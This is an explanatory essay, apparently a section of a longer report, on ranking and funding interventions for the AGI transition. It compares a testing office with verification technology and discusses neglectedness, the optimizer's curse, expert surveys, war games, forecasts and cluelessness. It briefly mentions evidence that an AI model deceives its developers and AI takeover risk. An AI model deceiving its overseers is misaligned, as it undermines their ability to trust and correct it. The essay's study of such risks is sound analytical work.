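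### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer based their starting sum on $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement, including $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published, and more than half of the total disappeared.

Much more money may now be on the way. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which could amount to tens of billions of dollars at the company's $350 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2026). A February funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and the company then let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Most of the promised money is in shares of a single company, so the FTX episode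 is a reason not to rely on it until donors have sold the shares.

Anthropic's shares may be worth a great deal if AGI comes soon, but funders will have little time to use the proceeds. If AI stalls, they will have more time, but the shares may have crashed. Donors who want money for later scenarios therefore have a reason to sell some shares early and invest the proceeds outside AI.

The expected date has moved closer too. When Cook and Corlouer wrote, Metaculus' median forecast for a general AI system was 2040, about 18 years away. By July 2026 it was October 2032, about six years away. In the model, more money and less time both raise the recommended spending rate. In the table's nearest column, for AGI eight years away, that rate is 25 to 35 percent a year.

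Those rates would be hard to achieve. At 30 percent, a fund of $20 billion would have to spend $6 billion in its first year. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. The model also leaves out research that the funder doesn't pay for, and Cook and Corlouer expect this omission to be its biggest weakness. AI companies and governments now pay for some of that research, so the funder's money may make less difference than it does in the model.

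In Cotton-Barratt's first model, someone who now thinks AI is equally likely to arrive before and after 2035 would replace 0.22 with 1, which raises the ratio from 3.3 to 15. But if AI safety grew faster than his colleagues expected in 2015, people have done far more work for an early arrival than they predicted. If the total work for a later arrival ends up only twice as large as the work for an early one, rather than ten times, the ratio falls back to 3.

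### Covering several dates

People who work on the transition can plan for different dates. Ord's rule for dividing work between topics also applies to dates. If a given percentage increase in work would do equal good whether AGI arrives early or late, and the chance of an early arrival is 60 percent, then 60 percent of all past and future work should be for an early arrival. More than 60 percent of today's effort should go to that case, because in 2032 people will still be able to prepare for a late arrival but not for an arrival in 2028.

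Ord thinks governments should do much more to hedge against early arrival. But he suspects that people already working on the transition may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, though he can't see everything they are doing. He once thought he had no time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. He now sees only a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value.

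In his interview with Wiblin, Ord recommends that individuals specialise in different arrival dates so that together they cover the range. Even *What you can do about AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up to its well-known scenario of AGI arriving in 2027, encourages readers who can't contribute now to prepare for a later arrival.

Some projects are useful whether AGI arrives early or late. Forethought points out that safety research aimed at an early arrival also builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AGI takes longer. Projects aimed at a late arrival are less often useful if AGI comes early. For example, a student who will finish a doctorate in 2031 can do little about AGI in 2028.

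Splitting money between dates works well when the first dollars spent on each project do the most good, but it wastes money when a project achieves nothing until it is finished. Suppose the foundation has $60 million, the testing office needs $20 million and the verification technology needs $50 million. If the foundation gives each project $30 million, the office will have $10 million more than it needs and the technology will never work. The foundation should fully fund one project and look for another donor to fund the second. If someone else is already paying for the office, the foundation should put its money into verification, even if it thinks AGI will probably come early. Its grants don't need to cover every date as long as the field as a whole does.

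## By what criteria can interventions be ranked?

The foundation can fully fund only one of its two projects, a testing office or verification technology, so it needs a way to compare them. The best-known method comes from philanthropists, who developed it for the broader choice between whole problems such as pandemics, poverty and AI takeover.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed judging a problem by its importance, its tractability (how easy it is to make progress) and its neglectedness (how little other people are doing about it). 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, turns each of these into a ratio:

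- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

Suppose the problem is governments' ignorance of what AI systems can do (the numbers here are invented). Solving it completely would raise the chance of a good transition path by 2 percentage points, so each percent solved adds 0.02 points. Spending 1 percent more would solve 0.1 percent of the problem. The world already spends $100 million on it, so an extra $1 million is a 1 percent increase and adds 0.02 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.002 percentage points. If the world already spent $1 billion, the extra $1 million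 would be only a 0.1 percent increase and would add a tenth as much.

A problem can do well on two criteria and still be a poor choice. According to 80,000 Hours, ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and very few institutes try to prevent ageing, but many scientists think this would be extremely hard.

Neglectedness is the most disputed of the three. It counts in a problem's favour because the first people to work on something usually take the easiest opportunities. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, note that this depends on diminishing returns. Low spending is a good reason to add more under the logarithmic returns that Ord assumed. If returns are linear, the hundredth engineer achieves as much as the first, so low spending is no reason to add more. *Against neglectedness* argues that effective altruists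 give the criterion too much weight with very little justification. This has some force for projects like verification technology, which achieves nothing until it is finished. The best use of the next dollar might be to complete a project that already has plenty of money. People may also have good reasons for avoiding a problem, in which case 80,000 Hours doesn't count neglect as a good sign.

The result also depends on how broadly someone defines the problem. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. Similarly, "verifying limits on AI training" tends to look better than "AI governance", so an advocate can improve a project's rank by defining its problem narrowly.

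### Significance, persistence and contingency

Much of the case for acting during the AGI transition rests on effects that last, and a single figure for importance hides how long they last and whether they would have happened anyway. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder separate these by looking at some feature of the world, such as a law, and asking what an action does to it:

- significance = change in value ÷ change in how long the feature lasts
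- persistence = how long it lasts if the action happens
- contingency = change in how long it lasts ÷ how long it lasts if the action happens

Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency gives the change in value. Suppose a campaign wins a law on AI testing that does 3 units of good a year and lasts 40 years. Without the campaign, the legislature would have passed the same law ten years later. Significance is 3 and persistence is 40. Contingency is 10/40, because the campaign is responsible for only ten of the law's 40 years. The campaign is therefore worth 3 × 40 × 0.25 = 30 units.

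Significance has to be averaged over only the years that the action adds, because those years may be unusual. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a feature is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It would have existed in the middle two anyway, and the action adds the first and last. The added periods are worth 4.5 on average, persistence is 4 and contingency is a half, so the product is 9, which matches the total value of the added periods (1 + 8). Using the average for all four periods, 3.75, would give 7.5 instead. For the testing law, the ten years that the campaign adds might include the ones in which companies automate AI research, and could then be worth far more than average years.

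The two frameworks can be combined. An action may affect several lasting features, and adding up these effects gives an estimate of importance to use in the first formula.

### What timing adds

Neither formula has a separate term for the risk that a project finishes too late. The foundation can account for this risk by multiplying the gain from a timely project by the chance of finishing in time, which it has already calculated for a January 2027 start.

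A ranking also needs to include the chance that nobody else would have done the work. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 post, uses a simple model to show how low this chance can be inside AI companies. Safety research improves a company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company will pay for it until another dollar would earn more if spent on making models more capable. Someone who trains the company's models not to take harmful actions therefore makes roughly no difference, because the company would have paid for that work anyway, though a person who cares about safety may do it better. Companies have much less commercial reason to pay for a government office that could delay their products.

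An intervention is worth less if others would do the same work anyway, including later AI systems, and people should apply this discount consistently. Some dismiss research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale, because aligned AI could do it later. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* argues that if AI systems too weak to threaten a takeover can do research, they can also do alignment research, so the value of alignment research should be discounted too.

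Multiplying the three numbers gives each project's score. The gains are in percentage points added to the chance of a good path. Both the gains and the chances that nobody else would do the work are invented.

| | Testing office | Verification technology |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the project is ready in time and nobody else would have done it | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of finishing in time | 80% | 45% |
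| Chance that nobody else would have done it | 70% | 50% |
| **Score** | **0.112** | **0.135** |
| Chance of finishing in time if windows close sooner | 70% | 30% |
| **Score if windows close sooner** | **0.098** | **0.090** |

Verification ranks first under the original forecast and second under the more pessimistic one. If the office's chance stays at 80 percent, the order changes once verification's chance falls below about 37 percent.

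These scores are for whole projects, whereas 80,000 Hours measures good done per dollar. The office costs $20 million and the verification technology $50 million, so per million dollars the office scores 0.0056 and the technology only 0.0027. Choosing the office would also leave the foundation with $30 million more of its $60 million to spend on other projects. The technology's total score is 0.023 points higher, so the office is the better choice if that $30 million could add more than 0.023 points elsewhere. A third project only about a seventh as cost-effective as the office would add enough, so the total score is the right guide only if the foundation has nothing else worth funding.

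### Harm, reversibility and learning

A project can also make things worse. Suppose trial equipment for verification has a 10 percent chance of giving hackers a way into data centres, which would lower the chance of a good path by 0.3 points. The expected harm is 0.03, which reduces verification's score from 0.135 to 0.105, below the office's. The foundation should not multiply this harm by the chance of finishing in time, because the trials will happen even if the finished technology is late.

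Reversibility affects the size of the harm. If engineers could remove the equipment quickly enough to halve the damage, verification's score would rise to 0.120 and verification would rank first again.

Benjamin Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, thinks any intervention could easily make things worse, so he screens proposals before ranking them. He looks for ones that are helpful, or at least roughly neutral, on many different views. Among those, he prefers the ones most neglected relative to their potential benefit, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. Screening protects him from backing the wrong side of a dispute, but it can exclude a project with a large expected benefit because some people think it is harmful.

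A project may also teach the foundation something that changes its next decision. Suppose the 0.6 for verification is an average of two equally likely possibilities: the technology works and gains 1.2 points, or it never works and gains nothing. A small prototype would show which is true within a year. If the prototype works, the foundation funds verification in January 2028, with a 38 percent chance of finishing in time, and scores 1.2 × 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.228. If it fails, the foundation funds the office and scores 0.2 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.091. The average is about 0.16, compared with 0.135 for funding verification at once, so the foundation does better by building the prototype first, before counting the prototype's cost, even though it starts the main project a year later.

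### Is urgency a separate criterion?

Commenters on the forum post *Should we consider "urgency" as a factor of cause prioritization?* (jackchang110, 2023) disagreed about where urgency belongs. One put it under importance, since lock-in affects everyone who lives afterwards. Another put it under counterfactual impact, because if a non-urgent problem is left alone, someone else may solve it or it may go away. A third, Pablo, objected that adding urgency as a fourth term would stop the units from cancelling, and preferred to use it as a rule of thumb for finding promising problems.

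Charlie Guthmann's example in the same discussion shows why urgency is distinct from importance. Someone can press one button a year, and each button works only once. Button A is worth 1 unit and stops working after the first year. Button B is worth 2 units and works in either year. The person should press A first, even though it is worth half as much, because pressing A and then B yields 3 units, while pressing B first yields only 2.

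A is urgent to the extent that its value falls if the person waits. For the foundation, a year's delay lowers the office's score from 0.112 to 0.091 and verification's from 0.135 to 0.6 × 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.114, a loss of 0.021 in each case. So if another $50 million were going to arrive in a year, enough to fund whichever project the foundation had left out, the order would make no difference, even though verification has the higher score.

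The score therefore already accounts for urgency through the chance of finishing in time, so a separate urgency rating would count it twice. Urgency still matters when deciding the order of several projects, because scores for one starting date don't show how fast each would fall with delay.

Ord's book *The Precipice*, quoted in one reply to jackchang110, recommends giving priority to risks that are "soon, sudden, and sharp". A risk is sharp if smaller disasters are unlikely to come first as warnings. These properties help estimate the inputs. If a danger will arrive suddenly and without smaller warnings, other people are less likely to start work on it in time, so the foundation's grant is more likely to make the difference.

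### How a ranking goes wrong

The informal version of importance, tractability and neglectedness makes double counting easy, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. Someone may call a problem tractable because nobody has taken the easy opportunities yet, and then score it higher again for being neglected. The foundation could make a similar mistake. If its staff had already allowed for other donors when they put the office's gain at 0.2, they should not multiply by 0.7 as well. The office's score would then be 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16, which would rank it above verification.

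The factors also affect one another. If the window stays open for years, other funders will have more time to notice verification and fund it themselves. Perhaps the chance that nobody else would do the work is 50 percent overall but only 40 percent in the futures where the technology is ready in time. The grant helps only in those futures, so 40 percent is the right number to use, and verification scores 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.108, just below the office.

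MacAskill and colleagues also warn that multiplying average persistence by average contingency can overstate an intervention's effect. Suppose a campaign might win one of two laws, with equal probability. One would last 100 years, but it would have been in force for 90 of those years anyway, so its contingency is 0.1. The other would last 10 years and would never have passed without the campaign, so its contingency is 1. The campaign adds ten years either way, but multiplying the averages gives 55 × 0.55, or about 30 years. They avoid this error by dividing expected added years by expected total years, which gives a contingency of 10/55.

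Errors in the inputs multiply too. If each of the three factors could be twice too high or twice too low, the product could be eight times too high or too low, and verification leads the office by only 20 percent. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when the gap is four points, a hundredfold difference, and treats three points or less as closer to a tie. Verification's 20 percent lead is about 0.16 of a point on that scale.

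That standard may be too strict for two projects in the same field, because some errors affect both. For example, if staff are too optimistic about when the window will close, both scores will be too high. But the shared errors don't cancel completely, since the longer project loses more if the window closes early. A lead of 20 percent is still much too small to settle the choice. 80,000 Hours doesn't take its own largest gaps literally either, since it doesn't believe that some problems are 10,000 times as good to work on as others, as its scores imply.

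### The optimiser's curse

Even if the foundation's estimates are right on average, its estimate for the project it chooses will probably be too high, because choosing the highest estimate favours overestimated projects as well as good ones. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. When the true values are 1 unit apart, it averages 0.54, not 0.22, according to a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler. At that spacing, the decision-maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time.

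The curse also favours speculative projects over well-understood ones. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 projects. Each project's true effect, in lives saved per million dollars, was drawn from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. Half the projects were well understood, with estimates off by about 50 lives, and half were speculative, with estimates off by about 200. The speculative projects were no better on average, but one of them ranked first 93 percent of the time, usually wrongly. Choosing the top-ranked well-understood project instead saved nearly twice as many lives.

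Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would expect of a typical project. The adjusted value is a weighted average of the estimate and that expectation, and the weight on the estimate is:

1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, the estimate gets a weight of 0.8 for a well-understood project and 0.2 for a speculative one. The remaining weight goes to the result of a typical project, which saves nobody, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 in the first case and 50 in the second. With this adjustment, the evaluator chose correctly between the best-looking project of each kind about 75 percent of the time, up from about 30 percent.

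Suppose the foundation thinks a typical project of this sort gains 0.1 points. It knows a lot about government offices, so it gives its estimate for the testing office a weight of 0.8. Nobody has built the verification technology, so that estimate gets a weight of 0.5. The office's estimated gain falls from 0.2 to 0.18, and verification's from 0.6 to 0.35. The scores become 0.18 × 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.101 for the office and 0.35 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.079 for verification, which puts the office clearly ahead.

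The adjustment is only as accurate as the estimates of the two spreads, and nobody can observe either spread directly outside a simulation. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the options together as a group. This method works best with many comparable options, but few interventions in the AGI transition are comparable. Errors that affect every project equally don't change the ranking, so an adjustment that treats all errors as independent will be too large. GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly because of such difficulties, but it discounts weak evidence case by case. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming children by 0.13 because nearly all the evidence that deworming raises their later income comes from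 a single experiment.

A foundation that cannot estimate the spreads can still check its leading project more thoroughly before funding it, since that project is the most likely to be overestimated. titotal points out that ranking projects by intuition introduces errors too, so people will still tend to choose the project they have most overrated.

### Work that depends on other people

Scoring projects one at a time can also lead funders to reject two projects that would be excellent together. Suppose one funder could train inspectors for an AI treaty and another could persuade governments to admit them. Either project is worthless alone, but together they would add 0.4 to the chance of a good path. If each funder sees a 20 percent chance that the other will go ahead, each scores its own project at 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Both would rather fund something like the testing office, which scores 0.112.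 Even if there were two such offices to fund, the funders would add only 0.224 in total, just over half of the 0.4 they could have added.

*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* favours interventions where even a little success helps a little, and which can help even if other people badly neglect theirs. That is sensible advice for someone who can't influence what others do, but if every funder follows it, nobody will train the inspectors or persuade the governments. 80,000 Hours recommends that people who can coordinate should work out the best division of effort for the whole group, then ask what each member is best placed to do. The two funders could score the inspectors and the diplomacy as one project, and each could make its grant conditional on the other's.

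## Can anyone tell in advance which interventions will help?

The foundation's scores depend on invented figures for how much good each project would do. A real foundation could ask experts, watch people act out an AI crisis, or commission forecasts of what each project would change, but none of these methods has yet produced a figure that could replace the invented ones. Some philosophers doubt that anything could, because they think nobody can tell whether the total effect of such an action will be good or bad.

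### What experts recommend

The most detailed ranking covers technical research. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers on behalf of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and 53 took part. From a list of 105 research areas, the respondents rated the ones they knew about. They used a scale of 1 to 5 to show how far they agreed with two statements:

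- Solving the area's core problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage).
- About $10 million of extra money over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get each area's "promise". Predicting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, and testing whether AI can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second. Six of the top ten areas involve better tests of dangerous capabilities, which is mildly encouraging for the foundation's testing office. But the survey left out governance, so nobody rated a government office itself.

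The ranking is fragile because only three people rated the importance of the top area. All three gave it a 5, and if one had given it a 3, the area would have dropped from first place to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited people who had written leading papers in each area, so many respondents were probably judging their own field. All but one respondent considered at least one area both important and tractable, but that is less impressive if they were rating work they had chosen to do.

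The survey also had no question about harm. A respondent who thought research in some area would make AI more dangerous could only give it the lowest rating, the same as someone who thought it useless. One respondent raised this worry about the top-ranked area, because the research could also advance capabilities that people can misuse.

Several areas scored well on importance and badly on tractability. Controlling who can access a model averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in its own ranking, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*. The most cost-effective priorities were shared resources, assessment protocols and ways of responding to incidents, while the most important ones tended to need governments or large institutions. A foundation that funds only what $10 million can achieve in two years would never consider the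 verification technology, which needs $50 million and four years.

The main attempt for governance is Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, by Max Räuker and Michael Aird. In October and November 2022 they asked 229 people with knowledge of the field how they would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and 107 replied. They defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a single project. They also asked for each person's "theory of victory", an overall plan for getting through the transition with lasting good results. Rethink Priorities put the findings in a separate folder with conditions on sharing them, which limited their use in public debate.

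OpenAI released ChatGPT just as the survey ended. One of the survey's organisers later wrote that this and other events had opened new policy windows, and that readers might now notice odd omissions. A list of governance priorities can become dated within weeks, though rankings of technical research may last longer.

Expert agreement can also be too broad to help anyone choose. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what AGI developers should do. The 51 who responded agreed, on average, with every statement. A regulator could infer that none of the practices is eccentric, but not which to require first. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers need consensus less than they need to know whether experts disagree over facts, theories or values. If one expert rates verification 5 because they expect China to sign a treaty,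 and another rates it 1 because they don't, the foundation can investigate whether China is likely to sign. It wouldn't know to do so if it saw only the average rating of 3.

### What strategy games show

In a strategy game, people take the roles of governments and companies and decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018, has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree" that the designers drew up in advance. A facilitator then works out what happens when all the moves take effect at once.

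*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects the lessons that three senior facilitators drew from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. The facilitators reported that races between teams were destabilising, and that international agreements kept emerging but then came under strain. They also reported that cybersecurity mattered a great deal and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

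RAND's Day After AGI exercises are shorter and more like a real meeting. Participants play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and have two hours to recommend a response to an AI crisis. RAND's Girven counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that the crisis in these scenarios is also a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI.

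These exercises are good at finding what a plan has missed. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), written after sessions on an AI-assisted biological threat, lists capabilities the government would need, including better biological surveillance and early warning. Participants who spend two hours in a scenario with no way to detect an outbreak may see the need for one more clearly than if they had only read about it.

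Games like Intelligence Rising aren't forecasts. Suppose that its players signed an agreement in 30 of the 43 games. That would not mean that real states have a 70 percent chance of signing one. Players face no real consequences for bad decisions, they have often come to learn about AI risk, and raising awareness of it is one of the game's purposes. The designers also set the game up as a race towards dangerous technology, so the facilitators' finding that races are destabilising partly reflects the design.

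Games could come closer to measuring an intervention's effect if organisers changed one condition at a time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe games that do this, though their own does not. RAND could run the same crisis twenty times with working verification technology and twenty times without it, then compare what the players decide. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one crisis, far too few for this comparison. Even forty runs would show only how the players behave, not whether their decisions would have turned out well.

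Written scenarios have the same strengths and limits. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends them for testing strategies because neither experts nor forecasters have predicted AI reliably. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes them as short stories about plausible futures that can help people evaluate a proposed policy. A story can reveal that a licensing rule has no provision for models trained abroad, but not how likely anyone is to exploit the gap.

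### Forecasts of what a policy would change

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some event happens, and a pair of them compares that probability with and without the event. Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts, such as how AI capabilities will develop under different investment or diplomatic choices. Very few such forecasts exist for the interventions people propose.

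The nearest thing to a large set of forecasts about interventions is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, and let them revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts judged how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They judged this both under business as usual and if governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

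| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

By these estimates, sensible efforts would cut the danger from competition by more than half and the danger from concentrated power by less than two fifths. Competition may not be the easier problem to address, because Saeri and colleagues cannot tell whether the largest reductions reflect problems that are easier to solve or ones that started with a higher level of danger. They also deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

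These answers aren't enough to choose between two grants, because the experts judged a whole package of unspecified measures and gave no estimate for any single one. The package was also defined as cost-effective efforts to reduce risk, so the question could hardly reveal a measure that makes things worse.

Better-designed questions would still face a difficulty, because what tends to accompany a policy can differ from what the policy causes. Take a treaty that limits AI training, with invented numbers. There is a 30 percent chance that the great powers are on good terms and a 70 percent chance that they are hostile. The treaty would reduce the risk of catastrophe a little in both cases:

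| Relations | Chance of a treaty | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 10% | 8% |
| Hostile | 5% | 30% | 27% |

A perfectly accurate forecaster would put the risk at 11 percent if there is a treaty and 27 percent if there isn't. The treaty itself removes only two or three points of risk. Most of the difference arises because states sign treaties when they already get along, but a funder might mistakenly attribute all 16 points to the treaty.

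Forecasters could separate the two effects by asking what would happen if a treaty came about for reasons unrelated to international relations, but nobody could check the answer. Only one of the conditions in a pair of conditional forecasts comes true, so the other forecast can never be scored. Forecasters can build a record on smaller questions with early answers, such as how many dangerous behaviours, planted in a model as a test, the foundation's office would detect in its first year. A good record on such questions would support the claim that the office is competent, but it wouldn't show how much a competent office changes the AGI transition.

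### Cluelessness

Better evidence could reduce the foundation's errors. The philosopher Hilary Greaves described a deeper problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). Almost any action has consequences that continue indefinitely. Most of these are unforeseeable, and together they could easily outweigh the ones the person considered.

Often this doesn't matter. Someone who helps a stranger across the road may delay a few drivers, alter when couples meet and so change which children are born. One of those children might become a tyrant, but walking past is just as likely to lead to a tyrant's birth, so the person can treat these possibilities as cancelling out and help the stranger.

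Greaves thinks some choices are different because there are specific reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions. Giving money to prevent malaria saves children's lives. It may also affect population size, economic development and how much the government does for its citizens. Each of these effects could be good or bad in the long run, and there are arguments on both sides but no clear way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. Interventions in the AGI transition look much more like the malaria case than helping a stranger.

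Mogensen developed the point in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). He models a person who can't settle on one set of probabilities as holding many sets, all of them reasonable. On one permissive rule, an action is acceptable unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every set. Suppose the foundation's staff accept a range of probabilities on which the testing office is worth anything from -0.1 to +0.3 points. The rule then permits them either to fund the office or to do nothing. A 10 percent discount on the cost would break an exact tie between the two options, but here it would barely shift the range, so both would still be permitted. Mogensen argues that on such assumptions we may not even be able to say that giving to an effective malaria charity is better than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children.

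He presents this as an unsolved problem, not as advice to give to either. Staff could avoid the problem by insisting on a single best guess, such as +0.1. But if they had no more reason to choose +0.1 than -0.05, their decision would depend on an arbitrary choice. Other decision rules give different answers when probabilities are this uncertain.

### Effects that fade and effects nobody has imagined

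Christian Tarsney's model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) gives more reason for hope. Suppose an action puts the world into a better state, but unrelated events wipe out the difference it made at a constant yearly rate, *r*. The chance that the difference survives for *t* years is e^(-*rt*). If the better state is worth *v* a year, the expected total value is *v* ÷ *r*. The action is worth a hundred years of the better state if *r* is 1 percent, but only five years if *r* is 20 percent.

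Events could overturn most achievements during the AGI transition, and hardly any once the world settles down. If the rate were 20 percent a year for ten years and 0.1 percent a year afterwards (both figures are invented), an achievement would last about 140 years on average. Only about four of those years would fall within the transition. The other 135 or so depend on a 14 percent chance that the achievement lasts through it.

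A funder who maximises expected value would accept that bet. Similarly, Tarsney finds that simple expected value favours trying to influence the far future, but on some views about what the future holds, only because of tiny probabilities of enormous gains. His model also assumes that people know which state is better and that the action pushes towards it. An effect can fade in the model but cannot turn from a benefit into a harm, so it does not resolve Greaves's concern.

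Anthony DiGiovanni's essay series *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance* (2025) argues that people who care impartially about all consequences should often suspend judgement about whether an action makes the world better. Calculating an expected value requires a list of possible outcomes, but people's lists are incomplete and many of the entries are too vague to evaluate. DiGiovanni argues that people aren't justified in assuming the missing outcomes are as likely to be good as bad, because the outcomes they happen to think of are not a fair sample.

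Refrigeration shows how this can happen. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. The new chemicals were better on every effect the chemists could have listed. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. A longer list in 1930 would not have helped unless someone had already understood the chemistry of the upper atmosphere.

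The same history also gives some reason for hope, because governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out and the ozone layer is recovering. This supports Collingridge's preference for mistakes that people can notice and correct. Preserving that ability counts in an action's favour, even if nobody can list the action's effects. DiGiovanni could reply that actions meant to preserve it will also have effects nobody imagined.

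All these arguments are most damaging to people who want to do the most good across the whole future. A legislator who mainly wants her constituents to be safe and employed in 2035 needs to predict much less.

### A pause and a warning

The disagreement over pausing AI shows how complex cluelessness arises. If the leading company stops training for six months, its researchers have more time to make its systems safe, but a less careful rival may catch up. Suppose the pause adds 4 percentage points to the chance of avoiding AI takeover if the leader keeps its lead, and subtracts 10 if a careless rival overtakes it. If the chance of being overtaken is 25 percent, the pause raises the expected chance of avoiding takeover by half a point, but at 30 percent it lowers it by a fifth of a point. The pause becomes harmful at just under 29 percent, and nobody can estimate the behaviour of rival companies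 that precisely.

These numbers describe one company acting alone. If all the leading developers paused together and could verify each other's pauses, each would be much less likely to be overtaken. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theoretic study for RAND, finds that risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or misalignment, could create the conditions for rivals to cooperate. Much of the uncertainty about whether a pause would help comes from lumping together pauses that would have different effects.

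Describing a six-month training pause precisely doesn't remove all the uncertainty about whether it would help. Chips may keep accumulating during the pause, so progress afterwards could be faster than before. Researchers might also spend the six months on safety methods that don't work for stronger systems.

Publicity has a similar problem. Warning the public that AI is becoming dangerous may persuade legislators to regulate it, but it may also convince investors and generals that AI is powerful enough to be worth having. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close, but the warning helped start the American effort that built one, and by 1945 Szilard was petitioning against its use. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because of the risk of helping rivals.

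A warning's effect depends heavily on who hears it and what they can do. An official who can order tests can use evidence that a model deceives its developers. A rival company learns little from that evidence about building a better model, but it would gain a great deal from details of a faster training method. The foundation could therefore have its testing office publish the dangers it finds and keep the methods that produced the capabilities confidential. This removes one obvious way of doing harm, but a government could still read about the dangers and decide that it needs such a system before its enemies get one.

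### Reasons to act anyway

Doing nothing also has unforeseeable consequences, so cluelessness is no reason to keep the money. People who want to act still need some reason to think their action will help, and they have offered several.

Some point out that the AGI transition is near. If the important events will happen within ten years, people don't have to predict the distant future. They already know which companies lead, how governments make laws and roughly how today's models work. For example, a funder in 2026 can reasonably expect that an office with good staff and access to models will find some dangerous behaviour that companies missed.

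An intervention's first few effects are easier to foresee because the transition is near. But the recent speed-up at Anthropic surprised even the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters study little besides AI progress. Also, the main reason to care about the transition is that its effects may last. Someone who argues that a project matters because of lock-in can't ignore what happens after 2036 when judging whether the project does good.

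A second reply is that people can aim for an intermediate state instead of an ideal future. This might be a world in which AI has not taken over, no small group holds all the power and people can still correct their mistakes. People can prefer a position that keeps most good futures possible without knowing which future is best. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* suggests that a theory of victory should be plausible, sustainable and specific enough to guide action. People can also check progress towards an intermediate state long before they can tell whether the transition has gone well. By 2029, for example, the foundation could see whether countries were any closer to being able to verify each other's AI training.

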